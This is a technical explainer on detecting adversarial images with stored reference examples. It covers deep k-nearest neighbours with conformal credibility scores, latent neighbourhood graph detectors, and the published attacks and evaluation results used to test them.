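# Deep k-Nearest Neighbours and Latent Neighbourhood Graphs: Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Stored Reference Examples

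## What is a reference-set detector?

A reference-set detector is a program that detects adversarial examples by comparing a neural network's inputs with a stored set of examples, called the reference set. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the network misclassifies them. For each example in the reference set, the detector stores a representation, which is the vector of numbers that a layer of the network computes for that example. When a new input arrives, the detector gets its representation from the same layer, finds the closest stored representations, and uses those neighbours to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

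The two main designs both began with image classifiers. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which checks whether an input's neighbours at each layer share the predicted label. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent neighbourhood graph (LNG), which links an input and its neighbours into a graph. A second network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial.

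### Adversarial examples

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example as an altered input that stays close to the original but that the classifier labels wrongly. A targeted attack has to produce a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

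The change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. They attributed this weakness to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and sums the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the sum moves by about 10.5, even though no pixel has visibly changed.

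The classifier's confidence does not show that an input is adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25. It misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A defender therefore needs evidence other than the final probabilities, and stored examples are one possible source.

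Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a perturbation norm. Three are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 100 pixels by 0.03 each gives an L0 of 100, an L2 of 0.3 and an L-infinity of 0.03. Changing one pixel by 0.3 gives the same L2, but an L0 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.3. Papers often state an L-infinity limit as a fraction such as 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. None of these norms matches human perception exactly.

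### The attacks

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how quickly the classifier's error rises or falls as each pixel changes. Computing it requires the network's internal weights. Other attacks only query the model, which means submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Seven attack names recur in tests of reference-set detectors, and two of them refer to nearly the same procedure.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. It is fast and crude.
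- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the total change within ε. PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure, usually from a random starting point. A typical setting, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, is ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.
- Carlini-Wagner (CW) uses gradients to search for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form it minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where x is the original, x′ the altered input, and ℓ a penalty that falls as the wrong class's score overtakes the others. The constant c balances closeness against success.
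- AutoAttack is a standard battery that runs several attacks, most of them gradient-based and one of them query-only.
- Square is that query-only member, and researchers also run it alone. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the model's output scores nearer to an error.
- Boundary needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

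### Representations and their neighbours

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. In an image classifier, the early layers typically respond to colours and simple shapes, later layers to parts of objects, and the last to the class itself. Each layer's output is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the same picture in a different way. The first layers in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments output tens of thousands of numbers, while the single layer that Abusnaina and colleagues used for ImageNet photographs outputs 1,024.

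A k-nearest-neighbour search compares the new input's representation with the stored ones and returns the k closest. Which ones are closest depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. For a query at (1, 1), the stored point (1, 0) is nearer than (3, 3) in Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with about 2.8. But (3, 3) is nearer in cosine distance, because it points in the same direction as the query. DkNN uses cosine similarity and LNG uses Euclidean distance, so the two could pick different neighbours from the same store.

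A defender can use the neighbours to correct the prediction, by replacing the network's label with the one the neighbours support, or to reject the input. Rejection is easier because the detector doesn't have to identify what the picture shows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, report that researchers turned to it after most attempts at correction had failed. Its drawback is that every false alarm rejects a legitimate input. DkNN can correct or reject, because it returns a label and a credibility score that measures how well the training data support that label, while LNG only detects adversarial inputs.

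### Why neighbours might reveal an attack

All of these detectors assume that an alteration too small for a person to notice still leaves a trace in the representations. In one version of this idea, the trace is disagreement between layers. Papernot and McDaniel reason that an altered picture of a panda starts out close to other pandas but is put in another class at the output, so some layer in between must have moved it. Its neighbours should then be mostly pandas in the early layers and mostly members of the wrong class in the late layers.

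The other version, which concerns distance, is that an adversarial input lands where few clean examples lie. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *GeoDetect* for vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space. Their simplest score is the average Euclidean distance from an input to its k nearest clean examples, and a high score suggests an attack. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, adversarial inputs lie farther on average from random clean examples than clean inputs do. One assumption is that clean representations stay within a set distance of the surface where clean data gather, while adversarial ones lie more than three times that distance away. Whether this holds for a particular attack on a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

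Some experiments contradict the distance hypothesis. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that estimates how densely training examples of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the adversarial image was in a denser region than the original 80% of the time. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on the network, the data and the attack.

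### AUC and false alarms

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. The most common summary of its accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three adversarial inputs score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

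The AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold. In the example, the threshold must be below 0.5 to catch all three attacks, so the clean input at 0.6 causes a false alarm. This matters a great deal in practice, because clean inputs usually far outnumber attacks. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' neighbour-distance score reached an AUC of 98.60% on a model named ALBEF. At the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, it flagged 7.23% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,200 false alarms, so about one alarm in 77 would be real.

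Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the number of attacks that get through then depends on the few clean inputs with the highest scores. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) sets thresholds to target one false alarm per 1,000 clean images. At that setting, its adaptation of another GeoDetect score, based on the spacing of neighbours at several layers, caught between 13% and 27% of successful attacks, depending on the attack method. Wan and Yang trained this version on only 256 pairs of clean and adversarial images, compared with 8,000 for their own detector, so more data might have helped it. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that papers report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, but many papers on reference-set detectors still lead with the AUC.

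The AUC also depends on the attack. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried a different attack, aimed at the layers where ALBEF combines image and text. The same neighbour-distance score, which is computed only from the image part of the model, then had an AUC of 51.92%, close to guessing.

### Where knowledge of attacks enters a detector

A detector often scores higher partly because its builders knew something about the attack used in the test. That knowledge can influence the stored examples, a trained classifier that takes the neighbours as input, or the choice of thresholds and settings.

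LNG uses adversarial examples to build its reference set, train its detector and choose the number of neighbours. Abusnaina and colleagues start with a clean reference set, run a chosen attack on every example in it, and add the results to form an augmented reference set twice the size. They then train the graph classifier on clean inputs and on adversarial inputs from one attack method. To choose the number of neighbours, they measure how well a version of the detector catches FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 96.39% with two neighbours to 99.54% with five, and they chose five.

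A detector with a clean reference set can still be tuned using adversarial examples. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare inputs only with clean examples, but they set the detection threshold on a mixture of clean and adversarial ones. Model selection can also introduce information about attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a graph-based detector on PGD images and keep the saved version that best detects PGD on separate validation data. The original DkNN stores clean training examples and calibrates its credibility score on further clean ones. But when Abusnaina and colleagues used DkNN as a baseline, they trained all the rival detectors on a reference set with adversarial examples added. "DkNN" in a results table can therefore refer to a version built with adversarial examples, which the original did not use.

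An attack is "seen" if the builders used it at any of these points, and "unseen" otherwise.

### Three kinds of attacker

The remaining variable is what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study distinguishes three cases.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data and craft adversarial examples that evade it, relying on the fact that such examples tend to transfer between models. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters, and can add a term to the attack's objective that penalises detection. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular detector as well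 as the classifier.

How well a detector works depends on the attack and on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner retested a design by Metzen and colleagues in which a second network reads the classifier's intermediate layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against CW images from an attacker unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector evaded it completely. Doing so took a larger average L2 change (0.227 instead of 0.169), but the change was still invisible.

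The terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" can be confusing because papers use them differently. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses them for what the attacker knows about the classifier and treats knowledge of the detector separately. Abusnaina and colleagues use "gray-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker knows about the detector. Their gray-box attacker does not know that the detector exists. Their white-box attacker knows the method's steps and has the training and reference sets, but lacks the detector's parameters, and so knows less than Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker.

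## How does Deep k-nearest neighbours judge an input?

DkNN changes how an ordinarily trained classifier reaches an answer, without changing the network's weights. For each possible label, DkNN counts the input's stored neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for clean examples. An unusually high count means that the training data give the label little support.

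The comparison step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any measure of how unusual an example looks into a score with a known error rate on ordinary data.

### Collecting the neighbours

Before DkNN can judge an input, the defender runs every training example through the network and stores each layer's output with the example's label. These records form a clean reference set. The defender also holds back some labelled examples from both training and the reference set, to use as a calibration set.

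When an input x arrives, DkNN takes three steps:

1. It runs x through the network and records the output of each of the l layers.
2. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose stored outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the output for x. Papernot and McDaniel speed this up with an approximate search based on hashing.
3. It lists the labels of those k examples. The list for layer λ is called Ω_λ.

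Taking k neighbours at each of l layers gives l × k labels. A training example that is a neighbour at several layers counts once for each layer. In Papernot and McDaniel's main experiments, k was 75. They used four layers for the two digit datasets and five for traffic signs, so each judgement used 300 or 375 labels.

### Scoring each label

For each candidate label j, DkNN computes the nonconformity, which is the number of neighbours whose label is not j:

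α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of labels in Ω_λ that differ from j)

The sum runs over all the layers. It is 0 if every neighbour has label j, and l × k if none does.

Twenty disagreeing neighbours out of 300 might be rare on an easy task and normal on a hard one, so the defender compares an input's count with those of the calibration set. For each calibration example, the defender computes the nonconformity of its true label and stores the result in a list A. These examples have to be separate from the training data. A training example's score would be too low, because the example would be among its own neighbours and the network has already learned its label.

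DkNN then converts the nonconformity of each candidate label into an empirical p-value:

p_j(x) = (number of scores in A that are at least α(x, j)) / (number of scores in A)

This is the share of calibration examples whose true labels had no more support than j has now. DkNN returns three results:

- The prediction is the label with the largest p-value.
- The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.
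- The credibility is the largest p-value.

Credibility measures the support for the predicted label, while confidence is high when every other label has poor support. An input unlike the training data can have poor support for every label, which gives it high confidence but low credibility.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates the difference between confidence and credibility with 25 iris flowers. The task is to predict the last flower's species from its sepal length, which is the longest in the sample. With a nearest-neighbour score, the p-values are 0.08 for *setosa* and 0.32 for *versicolor*, so the prediction is *versicolor*, with 92% confidence but only 32% credibility. The prediction is correct, but its credibility is low because no other flower in the sample has the same sepal length, whereas two thirds of the flowers have an exact match. Low credibility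 therefore indicates that an input is unusual, and some unusual inputs are legitimate.

Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs, so they relied on credibility to pick out suspicious ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that the network labels it a bus. DkNN finds these neighbours:

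| Layer | Panda neighbours | Bus neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

Eight of the 15 neighbours are not pandas, so α(panda) = 8. Seven are not buses, so α(bus) = 7.

The calibration set has ten examples, with scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. Only one score is 8 or more, so the p-value for "panda" is 0.1. Two scores are 7 or more, so the p-value for "bus" is 0.2. Any other label has a nonconformity of 15 and a p-value of 0.

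DkNN therefore predicts "bus", with a confidence of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2. The label is wrong, but the low credibility gives the defender a reason to reject it.

An unaltered panda picture might have 15 panda neighbours. Then α(panda) = 0, and since all ten calibration scores are at least 0, the p-value for "panda" is 1. "Bus" has a nonconformity of 15 and a p-value of 0. DkNN predicts "panda" with a confidence and credibility of 1.

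Real images often fall in between. If a panda image has 12 panda neighbours and three of other kinds, α(panda) is 3 and the credibility is 0.4, even though the network clearly represents the image as a panda at most layers. Rejecting every input with a credibility of 0.4 or less would catch the altered image but would also reject this real one.

DkNN can also correct a label. If layer 2's neighbours in the example had been three pandas and two buses, the totals would be eight pandas and seven buses. DkNN would then replace the network's label with "panda", though credibility would still be only 0.2.

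### What the count leaves out

A label's p-value never rises as its nonconformity rises, so, apart from ties, DkNN always predicts the label with the most neighbours across all the layers. The calibration set only determines how much credibility that label gets.

The count also ignores the order of the layers, so it includes disagreement even when the neighbours don't shift from one class to another between the early and late layers. An ambiguous picture with a mixture of panda and bus neighbours at every layer would get the same score as the altered panda if the totals were seven and eight.

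DkNN's credibility score also ignores how far away the neighbours are. Every input has k nearest neighbours, even one that lies far from all the training data, and credibility is high if those neighbours share a label. An attack that leaves an input in a sparse region with neighbours of a single class would therefore pass. In *DANCE*, Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026) use two other scores in a conformal classifier built on vision-language models. One is how far down the list of neighbours a label first appears, and the other depends on how similar the neighbours are. They also learn a similarity measure for the task, because they consider cosine distance too simple to capture complex relationships between images.

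### What the conformal guarantee covers

The theorem for conformal prediction applies to DkNN only under certain conditions. The main one is that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Under this assumption, the nonconformity of the new input's true label is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it has about a 10% chance of falling among the highest 10%. More generally, the p-value of the true label y, p_y(x), is at most t with probability no more than t. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is at least p_y(x). A defender who rejects every input with a credibility of 0.1 or less should therefore lose at most about 10% of clean inputs.

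The word "about" is needed because DkNN's formula leaves out a correction. The standard formula, given in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), adds 1 to both the count and the total. In the worked example, this would raise the two p-values from 0.1 and 0.2 to 2/11 and 3/11, or about 0.18 and 0.27. With hundreds of calibration examples, the difference is negligible.

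Bates and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A defender has only one, and an unlucky choice can produce more false alarms than the nominal rate. With 750 independent calibration examples, the real false-alarm rate at a nominal 10% will rarely exceed about 12%, but with ten examples it could be far from 10%.

The theorem limits false alarms on clean inputs. It does not guarantee that DkNN catches any minimum share of attacks, because attackers choose their inputs, often after studying the network, rather than drawing them from the clean distribution. If an altered input has an unusual mixture of neighbours, its credibility falls and DkNN can flag it. But the theorem does not rule out an attacker finding an alteration that gives the input high credibility because most of its neighbours have the wrong label.

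The same problem affects conformal prediction in general. The method usually outputs a set of labels that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that imperceptible changes to the test inputs can drastically reduce how often the set includes the true label. Robust versions of the method restore the guarantee for every alteration up to a stated size, but they produce larger sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses another remedy, perturbing the calibration examples too. For DkNN, this would require choosing an attack strength in advance, which the original design does not do.

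### Tests on clean and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN in 2018 on three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The classifiers were small convolutional networks. They used a parameter search to choose k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 examples for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB. They took the calibration examples from the test data and left them out of the evaluation.

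DkNN hardly affected accuracy on clean images. Accuracy went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

The network's own probabilities come from a final step called softmax, and the highest of these was above 0.8 for almost every test image. Credibility scores were more spread out, especially on SVHN, which has more images that are hard to classify.

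Papernot and McDaniel consider credibility well calibrated if it rises in line with accuracy, so that predictions with low credibility are mostly wrong. But a p-value is a rank among clean examples, so some correct predictions have to rank low. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the MNIST version with the same settings. About 55% of clean test images had a credibility above 0.9. Since the overall accuracy was 98.83%, at least 97% of the predictions with lower credibility must have been correct. Rejecting images with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy to 91.15%, so the cut-off rejected correct predictions for nearly 8% of all clean images. This is within the 10% that the theorem allows, but it is a lot for a task as easy as MNIST.

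Papernot and McDaniel also gave the networks images from outside their training distribution. They compared average credibility with the average of the highest softmax probability:

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST (letters A to J in computer fonts) | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 52% | 15% |
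| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

The letters and animals belong to none of the classes the networks were trained on, so their scores should be low. But the two columns are on different scales, and credibility is also lower than softmax on many clean images, so a lower average alone does not prove better separation. The separation does look real for MNIST, where Sitawarin and Wagner's version gave clean images an average credibility of about 66%, compared with 6% for NotMNIST.

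DkNN can be used this way even when nobody is attacking the model. For example, *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) uses credibility to flag unusual inputs to a model that chooses radio beams for a base station.

The neighbours can also help a person understand a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but disagreed with the dataset's label. The MNIST and SVHN images they show from this search had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

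Papernot and McDaniel also examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the error as evidence of racial bias. In the last hidden layer, the ten training images of that class nearest to the photograph showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction became "racket", and the nearest images in the new class all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. They concluded that the football's appearance and position had contributed to the "basketball" label, along with Obama's skin colour.

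### Tests on adversarial images

The main security test used the FGSM, BIM and CW attacks. All three targeted the ordinary network without accounting for DkNN, so this tested a zero-knowledge attacker. The L-infinity limit for FGSM and BIM was 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each system labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
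|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovered most of the labels after CW but few after BIM. Papernot and McDaniel ran CW with its confidence margin set to zero, so it searched for the smallest change that altered the label. The resulting image can cross the network's final decision boundary while most of its neighbours still belong to the original class. BIM used its whole allowance for changing the image to increase the network's error. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM's images pick up some features of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks.

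The neighbours' labels supported this account. After the CW attack, fewer of an image's neighbours had the label that the network predicted. The number of different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer fell towards the output for both clean and adversarial images, but in the early layers it was higher for adversarial images. These images were therefore already ambiguous before the network produced a wrong class.

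Papernot and Frosst (2019) demonstrate the shift in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, using a small network whose input the reader can alter gradually. As the attack gets stronger, neighbours from the wrong class appear first at the output layer, then at the middle layer and last at the first layer. This pattern suggests that a weak attack leaves more evidence for DkNN than a strong one.

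DkNN still mislabelled more than 80% of the images attacked with BIM in every dataset, so its value as a defence depends on whether credibility exposes those errors. Most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, and for BIM on traffic signs the scores clustered around 0.2. By contrast, the softmax probability for a wrong label was often above 0.9 after FGSM and BIM. When an adversarial image did have high credibility, DkNN had often labelled it correctly.

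These results show that credibility carries information that softmax lacks, but not how many attacks a usable detector would catch, because many clean images also have a credibility below 0.5. To reject the traffic signs whose credibility clusters around 0.2, a defender would need a cut-off of at least 0.2, and the conformal guarantee would then allow false alarms on about 20% of clean images or more. Papernot and McDaniel plot accuracy at each level of credibility but give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Papernot and Frosst state that they do not claim the underlying model has become robust.

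The quality of the neighbours also depends on how the network was trained. Papernot and Frosst describe training a network with an objective that brings hidden representations of different classes closer together, while the output layer still separates them. On SVHN, credibility tracked accuracy more closely under FGSM and BIM with this objective than with ordinary training. They tentatively suggest that the hidden layers learn features that several classes share, and that an unfamiliar input ends up farther from the training data because it lacks those features.

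### The authors' own adaptive attack

Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN against an attacker who knows about it and has its training set. They adapted Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries method, which alters an image until its representation at a chosen layer resembles that of another image, called the guide.

For each test image x, they picked as guide g the image from a different class whose first-layer representation was closest to that of x. They then searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

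‖f₁(x′) − f₁(g)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where f₁ is the output of the first layer. They targeted this layer because each later layer computes its output from the one before. If x′ matched the guide exactly at the first layer, it would match at every later layer too and would have the same neighbours throughout. An attack on a late layer would leave the early neighbours in the original class, and credibility would stay low.

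The attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images with ε = 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images with ε = 0.1. These rates include every image that received a wrong label, whatever its credibility.

By that measure the adaptive attack was weaker than BIM, which doesn't target DkNN. With smaller limits of 0.25 and 0.05, BIM left DkNN with the wrong label on 83.2% of MNIST images and 82.1% of SVHN images. The 19.6% therefore can't be close to the worst case for mislabelling. The comparison is less clear for detection, since BIM images mostly had low credibility, while a good match at the first layer should produce high credibility. Papernot and Frosst later argued that an attack on DkNN should count as successful only if the wrong label also has high credibility, because a defender can reject the rest.

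Papernot and McDaniel defended DkNN mainly by pointing out that, in the successful attacks they printed, the altered digits were either ambiguous or had visibly turned into the digit that DkNN predicted. If a 3 now looks like an 8 to a human reader, predicting "8" is hardly an error. They argued that the attacker had to change the meaning of the image because the first layer responds to simple visual features, which are hard to imitate without drawing the other digit. They also questioned the usual practice of assuming that every image within a fixed L-infinity distance of the original has the same true label.

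The argument rests on their own reading of sample images, and they did not test how other people would label the images. It also assumes that an attacker has to imitate one particular guide image at the first layer. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. Their stronger attack in 2019 exploited this, usually without noticeably changing the digit when they limited the L-infinity norm.

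## How does the latent neighbourhood graph detector work?

DkNN counts the labels of an input's neighbours but ignores how far away the neighbours are and where they lie relative to one another. LNG keeps this information by turning each input into a small graph. The input is the centre node, stored examples with similar representations are the other nodes, and edges join pairs of nodes.

Abusnaina and colleagues designed LNG for classifiers that are already in use, so the defender does not have to retrain the classifier. LNG judges an input in five steps:

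1. The classifier computes the input's representation at its final hidden layer.
2. A search finds the input's nearest neighbours in the reference set, and then the neighbours of those neighbours.
3. A formula gives each pair of neighbours a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance between them.
4. A threshold turns each weight into an edge (1) or no edge (0).
5. A graph attention network takes the representations and edges as input and classifies the graph as clean or adversarial.

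### Building the reference set

The reference set starts as a random sample of 5,000 clean images. Adding an adversarial copy of each one brings it to 10,000.

The adversarial copies show where a particular attack tends to move images in the representation space. If a new input lands among them, that is evidence that it was made with the same attack. Clean neighbours alone only show where the input lies relative to normal data.

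LNG stores only the final hidden layer's vector for each example, so it searches only one layer. The whole process still took about 1.5 seconds per image in Abusnaina and colleagues' tests.

### Finding neighbours of neighbours

LNG links each example in the reference set to its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and does the same for the new input. It then follows these links outwards from the input. The first hop reaches the input's k neighbours, and the second reaches the k neighbours of each of those.

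Abusnaina and colleagues used two hops with k = 5. The first hop finds five stored examples and the second finds at most 25 more, so the graph has up to 30 neighbours. It has fewer if the searches return some of the same examples.

The second hop is meant to follow the shape of the data. Suppose the representations lie on a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Two points on adjacent turns can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. A single search for the 30 nearest points could jump from one turn to the next. Short hops between close neighbours are more likely to stay on the sheet, as long as the stored examples leave no large gaps.

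### Turning distances into edges

LNG links the input directly to every neighbour in the graph, whatever the distance. For two neighbours i and j, it computes an edge weight:

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × d(i, j) + θ))

Here d(i, j) is the Euclidean distance between the representations of i and j. LNG learns t and θ during training and uses the same values for every pair. The size of t controls how abruptly the weight changes with distance, and θ helps set the distance at which the change happens.

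Suppose training gives t = −2 and θ = −4, and the threshold is 0.5. The exponent is then 2d − 4:

| Distance | Exponent | Weight | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | No |

With these values, LNG connects every pair of neighbours that are at most 2 apart. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would lower this limit to about 1.3.

The formula joins near pairs only if t is negative. With t = 2 and θ = 4, the weights would be 0.12 at distance 1 and 0.88 at distance 3, so LNG would join distant pairs and separate close ones. Abusnaina and colleagues do not state that t must be negative, but they say that the final edges join nodes closer than a cut-off distance. Visa, where most of them worked, applied for a patent on the method, and one claim describes an edge weight that is "inversely correlated with the distance" (Prosecution Insights, *Detecting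 Adversarial Examples Using Latent Neighborhood Graphs*, 2026), which also implies a negative t.

The resulting edges differ from the links used in the search. A nearest-neighbour search always returns k examples, so it can include an isolated example at distance 3, but the learned rule removes that link. In a crowded region, two examples at distance 1 may not be among each other's five nearest, but the learned rule joins them. The number of edges therefore indicates how tightly the neighbours cluster.

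The formula adapts one from *Latent Patient Network Learning for Automatic Diagnosis* (Cosmo, Kazi and colleagues, 2020), which used graphs whose nodes were patients and whose edges joined similar patients. On data from 564 people in an Alzheimer's study, its network with learned edges correctly diagnosed 92.91% of patients, compared with 81.00% for an earlier graph network with edges fixed in advance. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the edges may not explain the whole gain.

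Cosmo and colleagues kept the weights between 0 and 1 during training because a network learns by measuring how small changes to its parameters affect its error. In the example above, changing θ from −4 to −3.9 lowers the weight at distance 1 from 0.88 to 0.87. If the weight is rounded to 1, the same small change has no effect, so it can't be used to work out which way to move θ. Abusnaina and colleagues do not explain how they learned t and θ while also rounding the weights. They say only that they tried different thresholds and kept the one that worked best in validation.

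A single cut-off distance may not suit all the data. LNG applies the same cut-off to classes whose images cluster tightly and to classes whose images are spread out. Cosmo and colleagues raise the same problem for their own method and suggest learning a separate threshold for each patient.

### What graph attention does

The graph classifier takes a table of the nodes' representations and a table of the edges as input. Neither records a neighbour's class or whether the neighbour is adversarial, so if adversarial neighbours help detection, the network must learn to recognise them from their representations.

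The network begins with four graph attention layers, a design introduced by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*. Each layer replaces every node's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and those of the nodes joined to it. To update node i, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies every node's vector h by the same learned matrix W.
2. For node i itself and each node j joined to it, it computes a score e(i, j) from the pair Wh(i) and Wh(j), using learned weights.
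3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(e(i, j)) by the sum of these exponentials.
4. It adds up the vectors Wh(j), multiplied by their weights, and usually applies a further nonlinear function.

The edges determine which nodes can influence each other, and the attention weights set the strength of that influence. Suppose a node has edges to nodes P and Q, with scores of 1 for the node itself, 2 for P and 0 for Q. The weights are then about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the three transformed vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the node's new vector is about (0.33, 0.76), before any nonlinear function is applied. Removing the edge to P changes the weights to about 0.73 for the node itself and 0.27 for Q, and the new vector becomes about (1.00, 0.27).

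Each attention layer spreads information further through the graph. After one layer, the input's vector includes information from all its neighbours, because LNG connects the input to each of them. After two, it also reflects how those neighbours relate to one another. After the four attention layers, LNG has an ordinary layer of 512 units and an output layer with two values, one for clean and one for adversarial.

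Training adjusts the attention weights, t and θ together to reduce classification errors. The training inputs are the reference images and adversarial versions of them, so the neighbour search for a reference image could return its own stored copy at distance 0. The authors do not say whether the search skips that copy. If it doesn't, the training graphs would contain a clue that is missing from graphs of new inputs.

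### How LNG differs from DkNN

| | DkNN | LNG |
|---|---|---|
| Layers searched | Every layer, in the original design | The final hidden layer |
| Reference set | Clean | Clean and adversarial |
| Neighbours | 75 per layer in the main tests | Up to 30, over two hops |
| Information used | The neighbours' class labels | The nodes' representations and edges |
| Decision | A count compared with clean calibration examples | A trained graph classifier |

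A trained classifier can detect patterns that DkNN's count would miss, such as an input at the edge of a cluster whose examples all have the same label. But LNG uses only one layer, so it cannot detect an image's neighbours changing from one class to another from layer to layer. It also has no equivalent of DkNN's conformal guarantee on false alarms unless the defender separately calibrates its scores on clean images.

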